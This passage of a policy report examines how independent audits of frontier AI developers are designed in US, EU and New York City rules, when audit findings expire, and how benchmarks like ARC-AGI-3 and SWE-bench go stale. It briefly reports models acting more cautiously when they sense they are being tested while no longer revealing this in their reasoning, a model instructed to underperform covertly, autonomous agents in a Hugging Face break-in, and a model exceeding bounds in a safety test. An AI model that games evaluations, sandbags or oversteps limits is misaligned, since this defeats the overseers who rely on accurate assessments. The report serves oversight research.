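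Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the related complaint that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and a company could hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the accord does leave these points open. The only people who must see the auditor's conclusions are the company's own directors and staff.

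Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met the December hiring deadline. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access in October, and OpenAI presented its four assessment agreements as fulfilling it. Whether these arrangements count depends on the wording, because the accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator" while the December statement mentions only an auditor. METR also takes no payment from Anthropic, so Anthropic has not "hired" it in the strict sense.

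The deadlines will help most at signatories that have disclosed less about outside checks. The accord does not bind companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, The Straits Times reported, but did not say who would sit on it. According to the accord, its measures may later become law.

### Proposals in Congress

Three main bills on frontier AI were before members of Congress at the start of December, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audit requirement would remain in force.

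Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a bad evaluation could stop the release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators would therefore have less to measure a developer against, and the developer could more easily dispute an adverse finding.

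The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies could not ask them to leave, so the evaluators would be much more like bank examiners than METR is. The draft would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

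Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). An evaluator's finding that a company had broken its framework would rarely prove such a risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Illinois's audits might never begin if Congress passed a broad override of state laws before 2028.

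All of these bills rely on evaluations whose quality is uncertain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. This is a bigger problem for the MONITOR Act than for an audit law like Illinois's. If a model's release depends on a test, an error in the test can keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through. An auditor of a developer's conduct, however, can often determine from dated records whether the developer complied.

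### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, but the Act does not require an annual audit. It accepts testing by the provider's own staff or by outsiders. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

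The Code of Practice goes further by requiring a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also skip them if it searches properly and fails to find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, a company could use the second exception in good faith. The AI Office should at least find out, because the signatory has to send it any external evaluators' reports or explain why there are none.

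The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model through its interface or source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. An adverse finding by a Commission-appointed expert can therefore lead directly to an order, while a finding under Illinois's law cannot.

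Conformity assessment is a separate procedure that applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself, without an outside check. An independent organisation, called a notified body, takes part mainly in assessing certain biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval.

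These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A frontier developer that sells a hiring tool built on its model would have to assess the tool, but the assessment would not show whether the developer had followed its safety framework.

### New York City's experience

New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

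The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Courts and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

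For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool or has decided its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

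Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool and published nothing. When a law lets companies decide whether they are covered, the published audits can omit the findings it was meant to reveal.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits, helps explain the low numbers. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that built the tools, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition until most companies considered their products exempt.

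In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two about these tools. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so few would have known to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

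The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The auditors had the same doubts about which tools the law covered, so some of these may not be violations. But a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference, which suggests that the department hadn't looked very hard.

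Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its computing and revenue thresholds leave companies less room for interpretation than New York's test of how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and only a few well-known companies will meet them. The state's list of developers will make a missing audit easier to notice. Its auditors must also state whether the developer complied, whereas New York's could meet their duty by reporting ratios. But Illinois still relies on one public office to act, and that office may see only redacted reports.

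### What an adverse finding sets in motion

The table compares what must happen after a bad result under each set of rules. It includes the EU's Digital Services Act, whose audits of online platforms now extend to ChatGPT.

| Rules | Who learns of the finding | What the company must then do | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | Publish it within 30 days | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million each |
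| White House accord | A committee of the company's board | Fix the problem | None announced |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office | Decide whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if not | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission and the public | Carry out the auditor's recommendations within a month, or explain why not and what it will do instead | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
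| Local Law 144 | The public, in summary | Nothing, if it has published the result | None for the result itself; up to $1,500 a violation for a missing audit or notice |

The Digital Services Act's "comply or explain" rule would be the easiest of these for Illinois to borrow. It leaves the decision with the company, which may have good reasons to disagree with its auditor, but requires it to put those reasons on record. The next auditor can then check whether the company did what it said it would. The rule can't force a company to improve. X declined FTI's recommendations and changed its auditor, but the public and the Commission learned of the refusal.

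Before any of this happens, the developer will usually see a draft and may dispute it. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a model, and a developer who disputes the finding or tries to narrow its scope. If the evaluator gives way, the board committee receives a milder report and has less to fix. The accord does not protect the evaluator from this pressure. Illinois's Act at least requires the lead auditor to sign the results, which puts a named person's reputation at risk.

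A serious finding may also be urgent, because a broken safeguard can leave people at risk during the months before an audit is published. Illinois requires developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the Act's definition of an incident mostly requires that harm has already occurred, so it would usually exclude a broken safeguard that nobody has exploited yet. The Act gives the auditor no duty to warn anyone, and the developer's confidentiality terms might forbid it. A better rule would let auditors report urgent dangers directly to the state.

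### Whether liability makes developers hide problems

An auditor's report can help people who sue the developer. If it shows the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway, a court is more likely to find negligence and may award higher damages. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid putting some problems in writing, as the ruling against Capital One suggests.

The summer's incidents have made this more than a theoretical worry. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Duball also relates a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. A cautious lawyer might now advise staff to write fewer such emails, which would deprive auditors of documents they need.

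A mandatory audit stops a developer from avoiding the risk by never hiring an auditor, but subtler methods remain. The developer can have its lawyers run an investigation so that the results are legally privileged, or brief the auditor orally and forbid notes. It also still has an incentive to write a vague framework.

Illinois's penalties may also encourage silence. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken its framework, and the auditor hasn't noticed. If it admits the breach, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it says nothing and someone later finds out, the maximum may still be $1 million, because silence isn't necessarily a false statement. The penalties alone would then give the developer no reason to admit the breach.

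Auditors can change this by asking senior managers to sign a statement that they have disclosed every breach they know of, as financial auditors do. A false signature could then count as a second violation, with a penalty of up to $3 million, and bring the total to $4 million. Even so, hiding the breach would cost less on average than disclosing it whenever the chance of discovery was below 25%. If the chance were only 10%, the total penalty would have to exceed $10 million for disclosure to cost less. The Act's protection for whistleblowers helps by making discovery more likely.

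One response is to protect audited companies from lawsuits, as the first version of California's SB 813 would have done. This would remove a reason to hide problems from auditors, but also much of the reason to fix them. People harmed by a certified model would also lose their claims. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

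The US Environmental Protection Agency has a narrower solution. Under its audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, and injured people can still sue. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and violations found through monitoring the law already requires.

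Illinois could adapt this by cutting the penalty for breaches a developer reports to its auditor before the auditor finds them, and raising it for breaches the developer conceals. People harmed by a model could still sue. Developers would still worry about what a court might read, and some would consult their lawyers first. But liability also gives them a reason to want an accurate audit, because a danger they find and fix before release is much less likely to end in a lawsuit.

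## Keeping assessment methods and results under review

Illinois will require one audit a year. A developer may change its models, filters and tools many times between audits, so a report that was accurate when written can soon be out of date. The tests behind the report can also stop giving useful results, because newer models pass them easily, have been exposed to the answers or can detect that they are being tested.

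If the product has changed, the verifier can run the same test again. This does not help if the test itself has stopped working, because the new report will contain no new information, even though it is more recent.

### How a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. They also want it to state what kind of change would require a new check. If any of the conditions fails, the conclusion no longer applies.

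Suppose an auditor publishes three findings about a chatbot on 1 March. The model scored below the developer's danger threshold for biology, its filter stopped all 300 test attacks, and the safety committee reviewed the model before release. The developer then makes three changes.

| Date | Change | Biology finding | Filter finding | Review finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | A faster filter replaces the old one | Stands | Expired | Stands |
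| 2 June | The chatbot gains web search and a tool for running code | In doubt, because tools may help the model score higher | Expired | Stands for the March release only |
| 15 August | A retrained model takes over under the same name | Expired | Expired | Stands for the March release only |

By mid-August none of the findings describes what customers are using, though the report on the developer's website hasn't changed. If the next audit comes out the following March, the public will have gone more than six months without a current finding. The review finding is still true, because it concerns a past event, but it doesn't show whether the committee reviewed the August model.

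A finding can also become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. Someone may publish a new jailbreak, or an incident may reveal a danger that the auditor never tested for. The list of triggers for a new check should include such events.

It is harder to decide how big a change must be to require a new check. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for AI, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material. Suppose a developer promises a new check whenever an update raises the model's biology score by more than five points. Four three-point updates would raise the score by 12 points without triggering a check. The rule should compare each update with the version the auditor tested, not with the version just before it.

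Brundage and colleagues suggest that the faster something changes, the more often it should be checked. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would prompt its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the model's answers and settings.

A simple monitor could send the public AI service the same few hundred prompts every day and raise an alarm when the answers shift. Even if it gave a false alarm on only 1% of days, the auditor would have three or four to investigate each year. An alarm wouldn't show whether a change was dangerous, so the monitor would mainly help the auditor decide when to investigate.

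Under the same proposal, a material change would automatically flag or downgrade a certificate until someone reviewed it. Other industries have versions of this rule. Aviation organisations, for example, must apply to amend their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. AI developers update their products much more often, and a strict rule could lead a developer to delay an urgent security fix to keep its certificate. The rule could let developers make such fixes immediately, as long as the auditor tests them soon afterwards.

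### ARC-AGI-3

Tests can go out of date even faster than annual audits. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that measures how well an AI system learns something unfamiliar. The player has to work out the rules and the goal from a grid of coloured cells, without instructions. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

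The launch figure in this table comes from ARC Prize (2026) and the others from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Frontier AI at launch | 0.26% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

An auditor who chose this test in March for an annual audit would have found it almost useless for the best models by September. It isn't a safety test, but a test of dangerous abilities could become obsolete just as quickly. The test can still distinguish between weaker models (Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, scored 0.42% in October), so an auditor could stop using it for the strongest models and keep it for others.

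Some of the rise came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company let it keep its reasoning and summarise old messages, as it does in OpenAI's own products.

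The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard setup, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. By September, it was testing both with and without such settings. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features. GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

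The standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted one comes closer to showing what a customer or attacker can get from the model. Because results depend on the harness, an auditor's validity conditions must cover it as well as the model. If a developer tests a model with a poor harness and finds it below a danger threshold, someone could later push it over the threshold with a better harness, without retraining it.

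The two earlier versions of the test, which used still puzzles instead of games, appear to have become less useful for a different reason. ARC Prize kept the questions for official scoring private so that models could not memorise the answers. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these, the model is hardly facing a new kind of problem in the private puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt neither named the test nor explained its colour code.

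Gemini could have learned the code from published puzzles, so this doesn't show that the private ones leaked. But it suggests that keeping questions secret isn't enough if they closely resemble public ones. ARC Prize now advises test designers to make private questions different in kind from any published examples.

A method for assessing models' behaviour can also become unreliable as models change. In August 2026 Transluce found that models were more cautious when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the average effect was small. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this. A verifier who relied on that reasoning to spot the problem might wrongly conclude that it had gone away.

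### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model edits the code, and automated tests decide whether the edit works. OpenAI had three engineers check each problem before publishing the benchmark in August 2024. The results matter for compliance because OpenAI tracks these abilities under its Preparedness Framework.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

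They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests required a function name that was not in the instructions, so many correct solutions failed. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. A model that had never seen the answers could therefore hardly score above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

But the models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact problem details. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

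Flawed test problems lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, but a verifier can't assume the two errors cancel out. When a company tests for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is the worse error, because the company may then leave out a safeguard it had promised.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it had checked for leaked answers. It later reviewed the tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, some of which had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. A verifier should therefore audit a replacement benchmark before adopting it.

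### Scoring how benchmarks fail

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, developed BenchRisk, a method for estimating how likely a benchmark is to mislead people who rely on it. They studied the documentation for 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 measures that reduce the risk.

Each type of failure gets a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and falls when the benchmark's makers have taken a relevant precaution. The risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk these precautions remove.

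One failure is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. Its severity is 0.8 and its starting likelihood is 1, so the starting risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, restricts such runs, which the researchers estimate cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate scores 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public reasoning test, has no such restriction and scores 0.

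The researchers add up the points in each of five categories and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100. Longevity is how well a benchmark resists going out of date.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI-1, private questions | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| ARC-AGI-1, public questions | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 |
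| HumanEval (programming) | 6 | 71 | 47 | 82 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 |

None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28 for longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the makers' goals. Most makers were academics, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work. The two versions of ARC-AGI-1 show how much this matters, since they differ by 43 points for longevity but by no more than seven in any other category.

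The scores have some weaknesses. The severities and likelihoods are expert guesses, and a co-author of BenchRisk also helped to create AILuminate, which ranked first. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. After allowing for chance, their agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. There is also little evidence yet that benchmarks with high longevity scores last longer, because the researchers had suitable data for only seven benchmarks.

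McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark makers score their own benchmarks on BenchRisk without providing evidence. The makers know details that outsiders can't see, but unsupported self-assessment is the problem that independent verification is meant to solve. BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist for a verifier choosing a test than as a ranking.

### A cycle for reviewing methods

A supervisor of verifiers could start by keeping a log of failures, recording what the verifier concluded, which method it used, what later turned out to be wrong and why. BenchRisk is a partial trial of this. The researchers added to its list as they worked through the benchmarks, and anyone can propose additions in a public repository. But it mostly lists ways tests could fail, whereas a log of real audits would show which failures are common.

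The log can't include breaches that nobody noticed. To estimate how many verifiers miss, the supervisor could plant known defects. Suppose it adds 20 false entries to a copy of a developer's records, with the help of a few people at the company, and the auditor finds 15. The detection rate is 75%, though with so few defects the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. If the auditor also found six genuine breaches, the best estimate is that there were 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 in total, including two it missed. This estimate is reliable only if the planted defects are about as hard to find as the real ones.

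Researchers have planted known problems to test whether model evaluations and monitoring tools detect them. For example, Kimpson hid training sessions among a chip's declared work, and OpenAI told Astra to underperform covertly. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial for audits of a developer's records and conduct, so the error rates of such audits are unknown.

Two teams could also assess the same system without seeing each other's work. If one team finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain unfound. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the problems that are hardest to find.

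OpenAI put this kind of review into practice when it checked SWE-Bench Pro for broken tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the test. Human engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. If a standard had allowed up to 30% of tasks to be broken, the test would have passed one review and failed the other. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could not show how many broken tasks the filter had missed. For audits of developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some of the work with equal access.

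After an incident, verifiers should check which earlier assessments covered the system and why they gave no warning, then design a test for what they missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, describes a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. Such tests are useful, but they can lead developers to focus on preventing a repeat of the last incident. Astra stayed within bounds in OpenAI's test but not in one of the British institute's tests.

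Supervisors should decide in advance when to retire a test. They could retire it when the best models approach the maximum score, when models can recite the answers, or when reviewers find too many broken questions. SWE-bench Verified met all three conditions to some degree, and OpenAI dropped it 18 months after publishing it. Without such a rule, a developer could keep reporting an old test because its models do well on it, or drop one because they do badly.

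Each revision should have a version number and a public explanation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* includes a dated log of changes to how the institute runs the test. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, the computing environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. It reran key models, whose scores rose significantly, and the main graph now shows only results from that version onwards. Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed", so readers know to treat the scores with caution.

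Developers' own figures need the same treatment. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five figures in its announcement of Astra after publishing it. OpenAI changed the stated hallucination rate, for example, from 4.2% to 2% and back. Such changes can have honest reasons, but an auditor needs to know which figure the company relied on when it decided to release the model. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI suggested companies should have to explain any change to a published figure.

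### Broken comparisons, secret tests and lobbying

Revising a test makes it harder to see whether models are becoming safer, because a higher score may then reflect a better model or an easier test. When Astra came out, many reports, including TNW's, wrongly compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two had used different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

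The best way to keep results comparable when a test changes is to run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. Running both costs more. Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000, and its best run with OpenAI's features about $19,000. Verifiers also need access to older models, which developers may have withdrawn. Replacing a test that no longer measures anything is still worthwhile, even if it means losing a clean comparison.

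Developers can't easily train models on test questions they have never seen, which is why Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, added more private tests to its index in September 2026. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. OpenAI could review SWE-bench Verified because its problems and answers were public. If a secret biology test had as many flawed questions as SWE-bench Verified, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and nobody outside the testing team would know why.

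As a partial solution, ARC Prize has announced that an independent academic panel audits how it tests models on its hidden questions. A supervisor of AI verifiers could audit their tests in the same way, and publish questions once it retires them, apart from any that would help someone build a weapon. Outsiders would find mistakes late, but verifiers could then correct old findings and avoid repeating the errors. Developers would also have to promise not to keep or train on the questions that verifiers send to their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding distinctive "canary" data to a test, because a model's ability to reproduce it later would show that someone broke the promise.

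Developers will also try to influence revisions, since a small change in a test can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 was partly self-interested. OpenAI asked people comparing models to rely on tests that used its recommended settings, which raised its own model's score. But it was right that the official harness understated what customers could get from the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would have the opposite incentive and might defend a harness that kept its model's score low.

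ARC Prize handled the objection well by adding a second result, labelling both and keeping the original test. Five AI companies sponsor ARC-AGI-3. There is no sign that this affected ARC Prize's decision, but a body whose tests determine whether a company must delay a release should not depend on such sponsors.

### Who should decide on revisions

Brundage and colleagues would give the task to their proposed "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need a government's final approval. They want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments to be able to appoint and remove members. These measures would make it harder for any one company or government to control the standards.

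Formal approval could be too slow for individual tests, since the best models went from under 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. More broadly, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of auditing stable and letting the methods change.

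Different people should therefore make these decisions. A public authority should decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a political choice. A technical panel under the supervisor should choose and retire the tests. It should be able to replace a broken test immediately and explain why afterwards. Developers should be allowed to submit evidence and get a public reply, but not to vote. California's working groups, which will include engineers from AI companies, could follow this rule when they help the state identify standards under SB 813.

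The auditor should decide whether a finding has expired, using the conditions in its report. Developers would have to tell the auditor about relevant changes, but should not decide which ones are material. If a model fails a test that the panel later finds to be flawed, the developer should still keep its safeguards in place until the model passes a better test.
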